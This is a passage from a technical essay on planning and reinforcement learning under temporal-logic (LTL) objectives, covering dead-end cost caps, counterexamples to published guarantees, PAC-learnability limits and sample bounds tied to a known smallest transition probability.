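$$v(s)=\min\Big\{M,\ \min_u\Big[C(s,u)+\sum_{s'}P(s,u,s')\,v(s')\Big]\Big\}.$$

Every dead end now has value $M$. Action a scores $1+0.3M$ and action b scores $100+0.1M$, so b has the lower score if $M$ exceeds 495. With $M=1{,}000$ the scores are 301 and 200, and the agent takes b. With $M=400$ they are 121 and 140, so the agent takes a, which fails three times as often.

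With value iteration alone, the value of z rises by 1 each round, so reaching a cap of 10,000 takes 10,000 rounds. If we know which transitions have nonzero probability, a program can find the dead ends by graph search and set their values to $M$ at once. It cannot do this for every state where a policy gets stuck, because another policy may reach the target from there. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) distinguishes states from which one particular policy never reaches the target from states from which no policy does. For example, the state (in, 0) is a dead end for a robot that always holds there, but not for one that jumps.

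Discounting also keeps the values finite, and some planners use it. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a dead end that costs 1 per step has value 100. But a failure at step 500 adds only about 0.66 to the cost from the start, so the agent can greatly reduce its cost by delaying failure. The cap avoids this because a failing run adds $M$ no matter when it fails.

### A finite price and an infinite one

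Kolobov and colleagues proposed three classes of problem, according to whether the agent can avoid dead ends and what entering one costs.

| Class | Dead ends | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| SSPADE | avoidable from the starting state | lowest expected cost |
| fSSPUDE | unavoidable, with a finite price $D$ | lowest expected cost, with $D$ as an upper limit |
| iSSPUDE | unavoidable, with an infinite price | highest probability of reaching the goal, then lowest expected cost over the runs that reach it |

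Their example of a finite price is a trip to a concert in another city. A business jet is expensive but almost certain to arrive in time, while a regular flight with a connection is cheap but may arrive too late. Missing the concert costs only the ticket, so the regular flight can be the sensible choice. Their example of an infinite price is an ascent of Mount Everest, where the climbers should maximise their chance of survival before they compare costs.

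Simply adding $D$ when the agent enters a dead end can make a state with some chance of reaching the goal rank below a dead end. Suppose $D=100$, and the only action in a state costs 1.01, reaches the goal with probability 0.01 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost is $1.01+0.99\cdot100=100.01$, which is more than the 100 assigned to a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state, by adding an action that costs $D$ and leads straight to the goal. The agent can then reach the goal with certainty from every state, so the ordinary theory and algorithms apply again.

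The cap in the 2022 algorithm is this giving-up price, with $D=\bar V/\epsilon_\varphi$. The paper's stated objective, however, belongs to the infinite-price class, since it ranks probability before cost and averages the cost over satisfying runs. The algorithm therefore solves a finite-price problem as a means to that objective.

Kolobov and colleagues give an example in which the penalty $D$ is too low to favour the safer action. The safe action has cost 3 and always reaches the goal, while the risky one has cost 1 and reaches it half the time. With $D=4$ the risky action has expected cost $1+0.5\cdot4=3$, so the two tie, although the safe action succeeds twice as often. They knew of no principled way to choose $D$ but found a suitable value easy to guess. In their experiments on 21 planning problems, $D=500$ always produced a policy that was optimal under both criteria, and solving the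 finite-penalty version was at least ten times as fast. Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, later reported speed-ups of up to an order of magnitude over existing methods.

### How the cap limits the loss of satisfaction

A large enough $\bar V$ does keep the loss of satisfaction probability within $\epsilon_\varphi$. To prove it, let $\pi'$ be a policy that reaches the accepting components with the highest possible probability $p^*$. Let $K$ be its expected cost, over all runs, up to the moment when it enters an accepting component or a dead end, including the final cost $\lambda g_i$. The capped problem can give $\pi'$ a score of at most

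$$K+(1-p^*)M.$$

Let $\pi$ be the policy with the lowest score, and $p$ its probability of success. Costs are never negative, and every failing run adds $M$, so its score is at least $(1-p)M$. Because $\pi$ has the lowest score,

$$(1-p)M\le K+(1-p^*)M,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad p^*-p\le\frac{K}{M}=\frac{K}{\bar V}\,\epsilon_\varphi.$$

The loss is therefore at most $\epsilon_\varphi$ when $\bar V\ge K$, and at most $\epsilon_\varphi/10$ when $\bar V=10K$. The bound also holds if a state's value reaches the cap although success is still possible there. The proof counts giving up in such a state as failure, but a real agent carries on, which can only raise $p$.

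Voloshin and colleagues argue by contradiction from the same inequality, but require only that $\bar V\ge J_\pi+\lambda c_{\max}$ for every policy, where $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a step. This bound can be too weak because $J$ averages cost only over satisfying runs. For example, let $\lambda=0$ and suppose the agent is equally likely to start in either of two states. In the first, it succeeds with probability 0.9 at almost no cost. In the second, it chooses between a careful action, which costs 100 and succeeds with probability 0.1, and a careless action, which costs almost nothing and succeeds with probability 0.02.

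Always taking the careful action gives the highest probability of success, $0.5\cdot0.9+0.5\cdot0.1=0.5$. Only a tenth of the satisfying runs under this policy incur the cost of 100, so $J=10$. With $\bar V=10$ and $\epsilon_\varphi=0.01$, the cap is 1,000. The careful action then scores $100+0.9\cdot1{,}000=1{,}000$ and the careless one 980, so the agent chooses the careless action. This lowers the probability of success by 0.04, four times the tolerance. The careful policy's expected cost over all runs is $K=50$. With $\bar V=50$, the careful action scores 4,600 and the careless one 4,900, so the agent chooses the careful action.

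The paper's worst-case formula for $\bar V$ gives a much larger value and avoids this particular failure, but a user who picks $\bar V$ by hand needs the stronger condition. Voloshin and colleagues write that a large value is enough in practice. In their five test tasks, where every action costs 1, they used values between 10 and 150.

### What the capped problem minimises

For a policy $\pi$ that never gives up where success is still possible, let $F_\pi$ be the average cost that a failing run pays before it enters a dead end. The score of the policy is

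$$p\,(J_\pi+\lambda g_\pi)+(1-p)(F_\pi+M)=V_\pi+(1-p)(F_\pi+M),$$

where $V_\pi$ is the normalised cost over satisfying runs. The corresponding equation in the paper omits $F_\pi$. Its proof of the cost guarantee also gives the returned policy and the optimal one the same $p$, although the result on satisfaction shows only that the two probabilities differ by at most $\epsilon_\varphi$. Each of these steps can make the returned policy differ from the stated optimum. The examples below have $\lambda=0$, and neither comes from the paper.

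Let $\bar V=100$ and $\epsilon_\varphi=0.01$, so that $M=10{,}000$. One action costs 100 and always succeeds. Another costs 1 and fails with probability 0.001.

| Action | Probability of success | Score | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| sure | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| risky | 0.999 | 1 + 0.001 · 10,000 = 11 | 0.999 |

The algorithm chooses the risky action. The guarantee on satisfaction probability holds, since the loss of 0.001 is within the tolerance of 0.01. The guarantee that $|V_\pi-V_{\pi^*}|<\epsilon_V$ fails unless $\epsilon_V$ is above 99, because only the sure action is probability-optimal and its $V$ is 100.

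A cost that is 99 too low is not a problem in itself, but satisfying the task no longer takes strict priority over reducing cost. A designer who sets $\epsilon_\varphi=0.01$ probably means it as a margin for error, whereas the algorithm will give up as much as $\epsilon_\varphi$ of satisfaction probability to save $\bar V$ in cost.

A higher cap would remove this example, and the paper's worst-case formula gives one that is high enough. But no cap can remove all such examples if it depends only on the number of states, the costs and a known lower bound β on the non-zero transition probabilities. Suppose one action costs 100 and succeeds with probability 0.5, while another costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.4999. With three states and $\beta=0.4$, the formula gives $\bar V\approx2{,}438$ and a cap of about 243,750. The actions' scores are then about 121,975 and 121,900, so minimising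 the score selects the cheaper action, although it is less likely to succeed. The corresponding values of $V$ are 50 and 0.5.

No algorithm can provide the two-sided guarantee here. If both actions succeeded with probability exactly 0.5, the lower-cost action would be optimal, with $V=0.5$, but if that action's probability were lower by one part in a billion, the higher-cost action would be optimal, with $V=50$. For any fixed number of samples, a small enough difference makes the two cases practically indistinguishable, so no learner can come close to the right $V$ in both.

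The costs of failing runs cause a mismatch that does not depend on the cap at all. Suppose policy A leads with equal chance to state x, where the next action costs 100 and succeeds with probability 0.2, or to state y, where it costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.8. Policy B leads to state z, where the action costs 30 and succeeds with probability 0.5. Both policies succeed half the time, and the cost of the initial step is negligible. Counting satisfying runs only,

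$$V_A=0.5\cdot0.2\cdot100+0.5\cdot0.8\cdot1=10.4,\qquad V_B=0.5\cdot30=15,$$

so the stated objective favours A. In the Bellman equation, every run pays for the actions it takes, whether or not it later succeeds. With a cap above 500, high enough that the agent does not give up in x, A scores $50.5+0.5M$ and B scores $30+0.5M$. The algorithm chooses B for every such $M$, and its $V$ is 4.6 above the minimum.

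The same pair appears to contradict a theorem by Kolobov and colleagues that every finite penalty above some threshold gives exactly the same optimal policies as the infinite penalty. In their proof sketch, they explain why a high penalty rules out policies that reach the goal less often, but they do not address policies that reach it equally often, which are the ones on which the two criteria disagree.

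### Counting satisfying runs only

Their paper also contains an exact method for the stated objective. It first computes $p^*(s)$, the highest probability of success from each state, and keeps only the actions that attain it. Among the runs that succeed from $s$ after action $u$, the proportion that go next to $s'$ is

$$\frac{P(s,u,s')\,p^*(s')}{p^*(s)}.$$

Replacing the original transition probabilities with these proportions removes every dead end, because a dead end has $p^*=0$. This leaves an ordinary shortest path problem whose solution is the lowest expected cost over successful runs. In the example, the new probabilities of going to x and y are $0.5\cdot0.2/0.5=0.2$ and $0.5\cdot0.8/0.5=0.8$. A has an expected cost of $0.2\cdot100+0.8\cdot1=20.8$ and B has an expected cost of 30, so the method chooses A. Multiplying these costs by the success probability of 0.5 gives back 10.4 and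 15.

The method requires knowing exactly which actions tie for the highest probability. An estimation error of one in a million can break a tie and rule out the better action, so a learner cannot use the method directly.

It is also doubtful whether A should be preferred. It ranks higher only because the objective ignores the costs of failing runs, as in the earlier case of the robot whose battery dies. The capped problem includes those costs, so most designers would probably prefer the policy that the algorithm computes to the one that the paper defines as optimal.

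### The part of the cost guarantee that survives

An upper bound on cost does hold. Let $\pi$ be the policy with the lowest score and $\pi^*$ the stated optimum. Since $\pi$ scores no more than $\pi^*$, and $p\le p^*$,

$$V_\pi\le V_{\pi^*}+(1-p^*)F_{\pi^*}.$$

The returned policy's cost therefore exceeds the optimum by at most the cost of the optimal policy's failing runs, averaged over all runs. For A and B the bound is 40.1, and the actual excess is 4.6.

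If the task can be satisfied with probability 1, the extra term is zero. With enough samples, sampling errors add at most $\epsilon_V$, so the returned policy costs at most $\epsilon_V$ more than the optimum. It may cost far less if it satisfies the task with lower probability, as the risky action does. Since $V$ includes the factor $p$, which is at least $1-\epsilon_\varphi$ here, the average cost of a satisfying run is at most $(V_{\pi^*}+\epsilon_V)/(1-\epsilon_\varphi)$. When $\epsilon_\varphi=0.01$, dividing by $1-\epsilon_\varphi$ raises the bound by about one percent.

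All of this assumes that the agent should stop at the first accepting component it enters, which is not always true.

### When one component blocks the way to another

Suppose two accepting components, A1 and A2, lie along a one-way corridor. Reaching A1 costs 1, and continuing from there to A2 costs another 5. A1 has a gain of 10, and A2 has a gain of 1. With $\lambda=1$, stopping in A1 costs $1+10=11$, while going on to A2 costs $1+5+1=7$. Both policies satisfy the task with probability 1.

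The algorithm returns the policy that costs 11. It fixes the value of A1 at 10, so value iteration doesn't evaluate leaving A1 for A2. The loss grows with $\lambda$, and at $\lambda=100$ the two policies cost 1,001 and 106. The corollary that a large enough $\lambda$ yields the lowest gain also fails, because the agent stays in A1 with gain 10 however large $\lambda$ is.

Voloshin and colleagues call this a blocking failure. They ignore paths between accepting components in the main text to simplify the exposition, and give a modified algorithm in the appendix. Their proof of the main theorem relies on the assumption that either all the accepting components together are the right set of destinations or the modified algorithm is used. The basic algorithm therefore does not have the cost guarantee when one accepting component can lead to another.

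The modified algorithm tries every non-empty subset of the accepting components. For each subset, it treats only those components as destinations, treats the others as ordinary states, and solves the shortest path problem again. It returns the policy with the lowest cost from the start. In the corridor, the subsets {A1} and {A1, A2} both give a cost of 11, and {A2} gives 7.

With $k$ components there are $2^k-1$ nonempty subsets, which is 1,023 for ten components and more than a billion for thirty. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that the running time appears exponential in the number of accepting states, but they expect few subsets in general. The number of samples does not grow in the same way because the same batch can be used for every subset. However, the batch must now also cover the states inside the components.

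Even the exhaustive search can miss the best policy, because it treats either all of a component's states as destinations or none of them. Suppose the agent enters A1 with equal chance at a state e next to the exit or at a state f that is 100 away from e. From e, A2 still costs 5 to reach. A loop at f avoids e, contains an accepting state and achieves the gain of 10. We ignore the cost of entering A1 and set $\lambda=1$.

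| Rule | Cost from e | Cost from f | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| always stop in A1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| always go on to A2 | 6 | 106 | 56 |
| go on from e, stop at f | 6 | 10 | 8 |

No subset allows the third rule, so the modified algorithm returns a policy that costs 10 when 8 is possible.

Voloshin and colleagues suggest that collapsing each maximal end component into a single state may give a polynomial running time, and leave this to future work. Collapsing is safe when only probabilities matter, but not when costs matter too. If 4 of the 5 units of cost between A1 and A2 come from walking to the exit inside A1, collapsing A1 removes those 4 units, and going on appears to cost 3 instead of 7. A correct version would have to record the cost of getting from each entrance to each exit.

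Keeping the states separate and adding an action called "stop" avoids this. In every state of $A_i$ the agent may either stop, at a final cost of $\lambda g_i$, or take any ordinary action:

$$v(s)=\min\Big\{\lambda g_i,\ M,\ \min_u\Big[C(s,u)+\sum_{s'}P(s,u,s')\,v(s')\Big]\Big\}\quad\text{for } s\in A_i.$$

This is the giving-up action of Kolobov and colleagues. Here it incurs a cost of $\lambda g_i$ and counts as success. One shortest path problem replaces $2^k-1$ of them, and a linear program solves it in polynomial time. In the corridor, the value of A1 is $\min\{10,\,5+1\}=6$ and the total is 7. With the two entrances, the values are 6 at e and 10 at f, and the average is 8. The controller needs one extra bit of memory to record that it has stopped, because the policy that stays in A1 may later pass through e, where a newly arrived agent should leave.

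## Why samples alone cannot settle a long-run task

The algorithms for finding accepting components and the route to them require known transition probabilities. A learner has to estimate these probabilities from samples, and for a long-run task an arbitrarily small error in one of them can turn certain success into certain failure.

### A leak too rare to see

Suppose a machine has one action, which keeps it safe with probability $1-x$ and otherwise breaks it for good. The task is G safe. The probability that the machine is still safe after $n$ steps is $(1-x)^n$.

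| Leak x | Safe for 1,000 steps | Safe for a million steps | Safe for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.999 | 0.368 | 0 |

The last column jumps from 1 to 0 as soon as $x$ is positive. With $x=10^{-6}$, a learner that draws 10,000 samples sees no failure with probability 0.99, and its data are then identical to data from a machine that never fails. Drawing more samples makes this leak easier to detect, but for any fixed number of samples, a small enough leak will almost always go undetected.

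A deadline removes the problem. If the task is to stay safe for 1,000 steps, a leak of $x$ lowers the probability of success by at most $1{,}000x$, so a leak too rare to appear in a large sample has little effect.

### The theorem for all LTL formulas

Yang and colleagues proved that this obstacle affects every formula without a deadline. In their setting, a learner draws $N$ transitions and then returns a policy. The user chooses a tolerance $\epsilon>0$ and a failure probability $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The learner is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) in an environment if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its policy $\pi$ satisfies

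$$\mathbb{P}[\pi\models\varphi]\;\ge\;\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{P}[\pi'\models\varphi]-\epsilon .$$

A formula is PAC-learnable if a single algorithm achieves this in every environment and for every labelling, with $N$ bounded by a polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$, $|S|$ and $|A|$. The polynomial may depend on the formula but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner is not given them.

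The theorem is that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed $H$, the first $H$ steps of any run decide whether the run satisfies the formula. G safe, F goal, FG a and the office-and-coffee task are not finitary, so they are not PAC-learnable.

### Two environments with the same data

The proof of the negative half starts with an agent in state g that should eventually reach h and can choose between two actions. In the first environment, action 1 leads to h with probability $p$, and action 2 leads to a dead end q with probability $p$. Either action otherwise leaves the agent in g. In the second environment, the effects of the two actions are swapped.

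In each environment, the right action, repeated, reaches h with probability 1. However, for any policy, the probabilities of success in the two environments add up to 1, because whenever the agent leaves g, the action that takes it to h in one environment takes it to q in the other. So no policy can be within $\epsilon<1/2$ of the optimum in both.

Until the learner has seen a transition out of g, its data have the same distribution in both environments, and in at least one of them it chooses a bad policy at least half the time. The probability that $N$ draws show no such transition is at least $(1-p)^N$. A learner that fails with probability at most $\delta$ in both environments therefore needs

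$$\tfrac12(1-p)^N\le\delta,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta=0.05$, this is 230 draws if $p=0.01$ and about 2.3 million if $p=10^{-6}$. Since $p$ can shrink while $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions stay fixed, no function of those four quantities bounds $N$.

A generative model does not help. It lets the learner draw from g without travelling there, but each draw still shows an exit with probability only $p$. The proof already covers this case because it treats all $N$ draws as if they came from g.

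### Extending the argument to other formulas

For every formula that is not finitary, some pattern gives one verdict if the agent repeats it forever, but after any finite number of repetitions, some continuation still leads to the opposite verdict.

| Formula | Repeated pattern | Verdict if it never ends | Continuation that reverses the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| G safe | safe | satisfied | one unsafe step |
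| F goal | no goal | violated | one visit to the goal |
| FG a | a | satisfied | a never holds again |
| GF(o and XF c) | office, then coffee room | satisfied | stay in the office for ever |

Yang and colleagues call the resulting infinite sequence uncommittable. They replace g with a loop of states labelled with the pattern. One exit leads to states that repeat the pattern forever, and the other to states labelled with the continuation. Whichever exit produces a satisfying run plays the role of h. A run then satisfies the formula if and only if it reaches h, so the same lower bound applies.

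The proof that such a pattern always exists starts by translating the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton. If no accepting cycle reachable from the initial state has a path to a rejecting cycle, a run has succeeded as soon as it enters an accepting cycle, so a finite prefix can confirm every success. Likewise, if no reachable rejecting cycle has a path to an accepting one, a finite prefix can confirm every failure. A formula is finitary if both conditions hold. Otherwise, its automaton has a cycle from which the verdict can still change, and the labels on this cycle are the repeated pattern.

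The positive half uses the product of the environment with a finite automaton, as in the earlier reduction. The learner receives a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts, and the outcome cannot change after $H$ steps. An existing PAC algorithm for fixed-horizon problems therefore applies. Its sample bound is polynomial in the sizes of the environment and the automaton.

### How existing learning methods behaved

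Yang and colleagues also tested 15 learning methods, pairing each of five ways of turning a formula into rewards with each of three standard algorithms (Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA). In the two-action environment with the task F h, they used five values of $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001 and 21 sample sizes between 10 and 100,000. For each of the 105 combinations of $p$ and sample size, they repeated the learning until they could estimate, with a standard deviation of at most 0.01, how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the optimum.

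For every $p$, this frequency rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but it rose later for smaller $p$. The paper describes the number of samples needed to reach a frequency of 0.9 as growing exponentially. But the tested values of $p$ decrease by a constant factor, so growth proportional to $1/p$ would also look exponential when plotted against them in sequence. The lower bound grows in proportion to $1/p$, from 16 samples at $p=0.1$ to 1,609 at $p=0.001$.

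A second test used a grid on which each move failed with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 and some cells permanently trapped the agent. The methods received up to 150,000 samples, and the results were similar. No finite experiment can confirm an impossibility theorem, but these curves illustrate the practical difficulty. A user who does not know $p$ cannot tell which curve applies, or therefore when to stop sampling.

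### Which objectives escape

At about the same time, Rajeev Alur and colleagues proved that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety tasks, as part of a 2022 framework for translating between kinds of task. According to Yang and colleagues, that proof gives one safety task that cannot be learned, while their own proof covers each non-finitary formula separately and also applies to learners with a generative model.

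Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) then gave a general condition under which learning is possible, in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. An objective gives every infinite run a score. It is uniformly continuous if, for every $\epsilon>0$, there is a horizon $H$ such that any two runs with the same first $H$ steps have scores within $\epsilon$. They prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable, by cutting runs off at $H$ and solving the resulting fixed-horizon problem. If a program can compute the score to any desired accuracy, the amount of computation needed for learning is bounded as well.

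Discounted reward meets the condition. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, the rewards after step $H$ add at most $100\cdot0.99^H$ to the total, which is below 0.1 from $H=688$. An LTL formula gives only the scores 0 and 1, so two scores that differ by less than 1 must be equal, and the formula meets the condition exactly when it is finitary. Long-run average cost does not meet the condition, because the first $H$ steps do not constrain the average over the remaining steps.

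The condition is sufficient but not necessary in general, so it does not identify all learnable objectives. It covers three objectives that researchers had proposed for such tasks, including a discounted reward built on a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem. If the discount is close enough to 1, the best policy for the discounted reward is also optimal for the formula, but how close it has to be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

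### What a known smallest probability provides

The two-environment argument works only if $p$ can be arbitrarily small. Voloshin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the learner knows a number $\beta>0$ such that every transition has probability either 0 or at least $\beta$. The number of samples may then depend on $\beta$, which the definition of PAC-learnability above does not permit.

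If a transition has probability at least $\beta$, the probability that $n$ draws from its state and action all miss it is at most $(1-\beta)^n$. This is at most $\delta$ when

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\beta)}.$$

For $\beta=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the result is 299 draws. The lower bound is smaller, at 230, because a learner that has seen nothing can still guess the right action half the time.

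The learner has to find every transition. Each state-action pair has at most $m = \min(|S|, 1/\beta)$ possible successors, so there are at most $|S||A|m$ transitions in all. By a union bound over the chances of missing each one, $\ln(|S||A|m/\delta)/(-\ln(1-\beta))$ draws from each state-action pair are enough to find them all with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Voloshin and colleagues use a confidence bound that holds for all transitions and all sample sizes at once, with total probability $1-\delta$. Let $\hat P$ be the observed frequency of a transition in $n$ draws and $P$ its true probability. The bound is

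$$|P-\hat P|\le\sqrt{2\hat P(1-\hat P)\,\xi(n)}+\tfrac73\,\xi(n),\qquad \xi(n)=\frac{\log(4n^2|S|^2|A|/\delta)}{n-1}.$$

If a transition has never appeared, $\hat P=0$ and the square root vanishes, which leaves $P\le\frac73\xi(n)$. Once $\frac73\xi(n)$ is below $\beta$, the true probability is below $\beta$ too, and by assumption it must be 0. It is enough to draw

$$n=\frac5\beta\,\log\frac{100\,|S|^2|A|}{\beta^2\delta}$$

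times from each pair. To check this, write $L$ for the logarithm. Substituting $n$ gives $\frac73\xi(n)\approx\frac{7}{15}\beta\,(1+2\ln L/L)$, which is always below $\beta$.

For an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, and $\delta=0.05$, the counts are as follows.

| β | One transition | All transitions, by adding up the chances | All transitions, by the confidence bound | Total over 400 pairs, by the confidence bound |
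|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 108 | 1,141 | 456,400 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 1,353 | 13,704 | 5.5 million |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 13,586 | 160,066 | 64 million |

The confidence bound requires about ten times as many samples because it also limits the error of every observed frequency, and the later planning steps depend on that limit.

The learner now treats every transition it has seen as possible and every other one as impossible. The simulator returns only possible transitions, so the learner can only err by missing one. With probability $1-\delta$ it misses none, and the accepting components computed from the observed transitions are then exactly right. Once the set of possible transitions is fixed, a policy's probability of reaching these components varies continuously with the transition probabilities, so ordinary estimates of them are good enough. Finding the set of possible transitions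 therefore takes a number of draws from each pair that grows in proportion to $1/\beta$, up to logarithmic factors.

In a Pacman test, where the agent had to find food and avoid a ghost forever, the theory required about 350 draws from each pair just to find the accepting components. The algorithm found a good policy after 11 draws from each. This is encouraging for that environment, but it does not show that 11 draws are generally enough. A transition with probability 0.1 has a 31% chance of not appearing in 11 draws.

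### Whether about 1/β samples are necessary

Voloshin and colleagues conjecture that the number of samples must grow in proportion to $1/\beta$, up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed $\delta<1/2$, the lower bound of Yang and colleagues already gives this growth, because $\log(2\delta)/\log(1-\beta)$ is close to $\ln(1/(2\delta))/\beta$ for small $\beta$. Only the logarithmic factor remains open.

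The argument for that factor is the coupon collector's problem of how many random draws it takes to collect all of $m$ equally likely coupons. Let an action have $m=1/\beta$ successors, each with probability $\beta$. Most turn up quickly, but the last few take a long time. With $m=100$, seeing them all takes about 519 draws on average, and about 750 for a probability of 0.95. The paper makes a sign error in simplifying its formula, but its result, $m\log(m/\delta)$, is close to the correct number, at 760 for $\delta=0.05$.

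The argument is not a proof, because a learner may not have to sample every successor. It can reject an action after sampling just one transition that leaves the component. If 50 of the 100 successors lie outside the component, a few samples are enough.

### Where β could come from

Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, call the assumption mild, since it restricts only transitions that exist. This seems right for systems whose randomness someone designed. For example, if a network protocol picks one of eight equally likely waiting times before it resends, each has probability 1/8. Even in such systems, the probabilities of independent events multiply. Three independent events in one step, each with a smallest probability of 0.05, give $\beta=0.000125$, and it takes about 24,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing such a transition even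 once.

For physical systems the assumption is much stronger. Nobody can work out from a gearbox's design how likely it is to seize, and a failure that has never happened has no observed frequency. Dividing a continuous space into cells can also make the true $\beta$ too small to be useful. If a robot's position has normally distributed noise, every cell has a positive probability, but cells six standard deviations from the mean have a probability of around a billionth or less.

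A designer can instead use $\beta$ as a cutoff and ignore rarer events, but the guarantee then covers only a limited time. If the ignored events have total probability at most $10^{-6}$ per step, they affect at most 1% of runs during the first 10,000 steps. This does not give a guarantee over infinite runs, which was the reason for using the formula.

### When the assumed value is wrong

Setting $\beta$ too low is safe but wasteful. Halving $\beta$ roughly doubles the number of draws. It also raises the paper's worst-case cap on the cost of a route, so the estimates must be more precise.

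The guarantee no longer holds if the assumed $\beta$ is too high. Suppose the user assumes $\beta=0.01$, but an action in an apparently safe loop leaves it with probability 0.0001. The probability that the learner has not seen this exit is 0.87 after 1,353 draws and still 0.25 after 13,704. If it misses the exit, it classifies the loop as an accepting component and returns a policy that eventually fails with probability 1, even though the nominal confidence is still 95%.

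If the leak does appear, the learner correctly removes the action from the component. The planner then overestimates the leak's probability elsewhere, because it gives every observed transition a probability of at least $\beta$. A transition with probability 0.01 should appear about 137 times in 13,704 draws, so one that appears only once or twice shows that the assumed $\beta$ was too high. Data can refute a value of $\beta$ but cannot confirm one, since a sufficiently rare transition may never appear.

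### Rare events missing from the simulator

All these counts concern draws from a simulator. If its programmers left out a rare event, no number of draws will reveal it, and $\beta$ may be correct for the simulator while the real system behaves differently. How much this matters depends on where the missing transition belongs.

| Missing transition | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| from an accepting component to a dead end | the reported probability of success from there is 1, the true one can be 0 |
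| the only way into an accepting component | the reported probability is 0, the true one can be 1 |
| between states of one accepting component | satisfaction does not change, but the cost estimate may be wrong |
| on the route, from a state the agent soon leaves | an error of at most the transition's probability times the expected number of times the agent takes that action |

The first case is more dangerous because the planner keeps the agent inside the component forever, while a short test on the real system may show no problem. The second case makes the agent too pessimistic. For example, it may ignore a door that opens once in a thousand attempts, although it could keep trying until the door opens.

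A simulator can also contain transitions that do not exist in reality. The planner then avoids harmless actions, which may raise the cost or rule out a component altogether. Adding suspected failures to the simulator therefore seems sensible for safety tasks, even when nobody knows their probabilities. Only the support matters inside an accepting component, so a rough guess at a failure's probability is enough to exclude the action that could cause it, provided $\beta$ is no larger than the guess.

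### Checking a policy that already exists

Akshay and colleagues study a problem that looks easier, in which the learner is given a policy and only has to prove that it reaches a target set with probability 1. The proof is a ranking supermartingale, a function $V$ that assigns every state a non-negative number. From any state outside the target, one step under the policy must lower the expected value of $V$ by at least some fixed positive amount. In a finite environment, such a function exists if and only if the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state.

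No number of samples that depends only on $|S|$, $|A|$ and $\delta$ is enough to learn such a certificate or to check a proposed one. The proof for checking uses three states in a row, where the last step, from $q_1$ to the target $q_2$, has an unknown probability $x$. Until that step appears, the data also fit a model in which the agent stays in $q_1$ for ever and no certificate exists, so the samples cannot confirm a proposed certificate.

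The argument has a gap when applied to learning a certificate. The function with values 2, 1 and 0 along the row is a valid certificate for every $x>0$, so a learner could return it without drawing any samples. Considering two environments closes the gap. In the first, state x leads to state y and y to the target, each with a tiny probability. In the second, y leads to x and x to the target. A valid $V$ must be larger at x than at y in the first environment and smaller in the second, and the learner cannot tell which environment it is in until it sees one of the rare steps.

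To obtain a certificate when $\beta$ is known, Akshay and colleagues have the learner estimate the transition probabilities, compute the expected number of steps to the target in the estimated model, and use this number as $V$. In the estimated model, $V$ falls by exactly 1 per step on average. If the sum of all errors in the probabilities is $\eta$ and the largest value of $V$ is $B$, then $V$ falls by at least $1-B\eta$ per step on average in the true environment, so the certificate is valid when $\eta<1/B$.

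The difficulty is the size of $B$. Let $D$ be the largest number of steps on a shortest path from any state to the target. The worst-case bound on $B$ is $D(2/\beta)^D$, and the number of samples is polynomial in twice this bound. For $\beta=0.1$, twice the bound is 32 million at $D=5$ and about $2\times10^{14}$ at $D=10$. The paper leaves open whether the exponential dependence on $D$ is necessary.

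With a generative model it is not, because a different certificate avoids it. Let $d(s)$ be the length of the shortest path from $s$ to the target that uses only transitions the learner has seen, and set

$$V(s)=1-(\beta/2)^{d(s)}.$$

From a state with $d(s)=d$, the policy moves one step closer with probability at least $\beta$, and $V$ never exceeds 1. The expected next value is therefore at most $1-\beta(\beta/2)^{d-1}=1-2(\beta/2)^d$, which is at least $(\beta/2)^d$ below $V(s)$. The decrease is tiny, but the definition only requires it to be positive. The learner needs to see one step towards the target from each state. For 100 states, $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, 73 draws per state are enough, whatever $D$ is. A learner that can only follow runs from the starting state may still need exponentially many steps to reach the states it has to sample.

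The condition $B\eta<1$ held in four of seven small test environments, but the certificate based on expected steps was valid in all seven. In the most extreme case, with 100 states and one rare transition, $B$ was 10,667 and the guaranteed decrease was −105.7, while the actual decrease was at least 0.958. Akshay and colleagues produced each true environment by slightly changing the probabilities of the learned one. The tests therefore show that the certificate stays valid under small errors in the probabilities, but they don't show what happens when the learner has missed an important transition.

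Samples alone can still prove that a policy reaches the target with probability 1. The learner needs to have seen a path to the target from every state under that policy, and the proof then holds whatever the exact probabilities are, even if $\beta$ is unknown. Without $\beta$, nobody can say in advance how long finding these paths will take. No number of samples can prove that an accepting component has no leak without a bound such as $\beta$, because the proof must show that certain transitions do not exist.

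## Learning without a generative model

LTL Constrained Planning bounds the number of samples drawn from a simulator that can start in any state the learner chooses. Nobody can put a warehouse robot into an arbitrary position, speed and battery charge thousands of times. Learners for such systems usually have one of three weaker kinds of access. With restarts, the learner chooses its actions but begins every episode in the same state. With one unbroken run, it chooses its actions but can never restart. With logged data, it has only the transitions that some other policy produced.

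### A chain of unlikely steps

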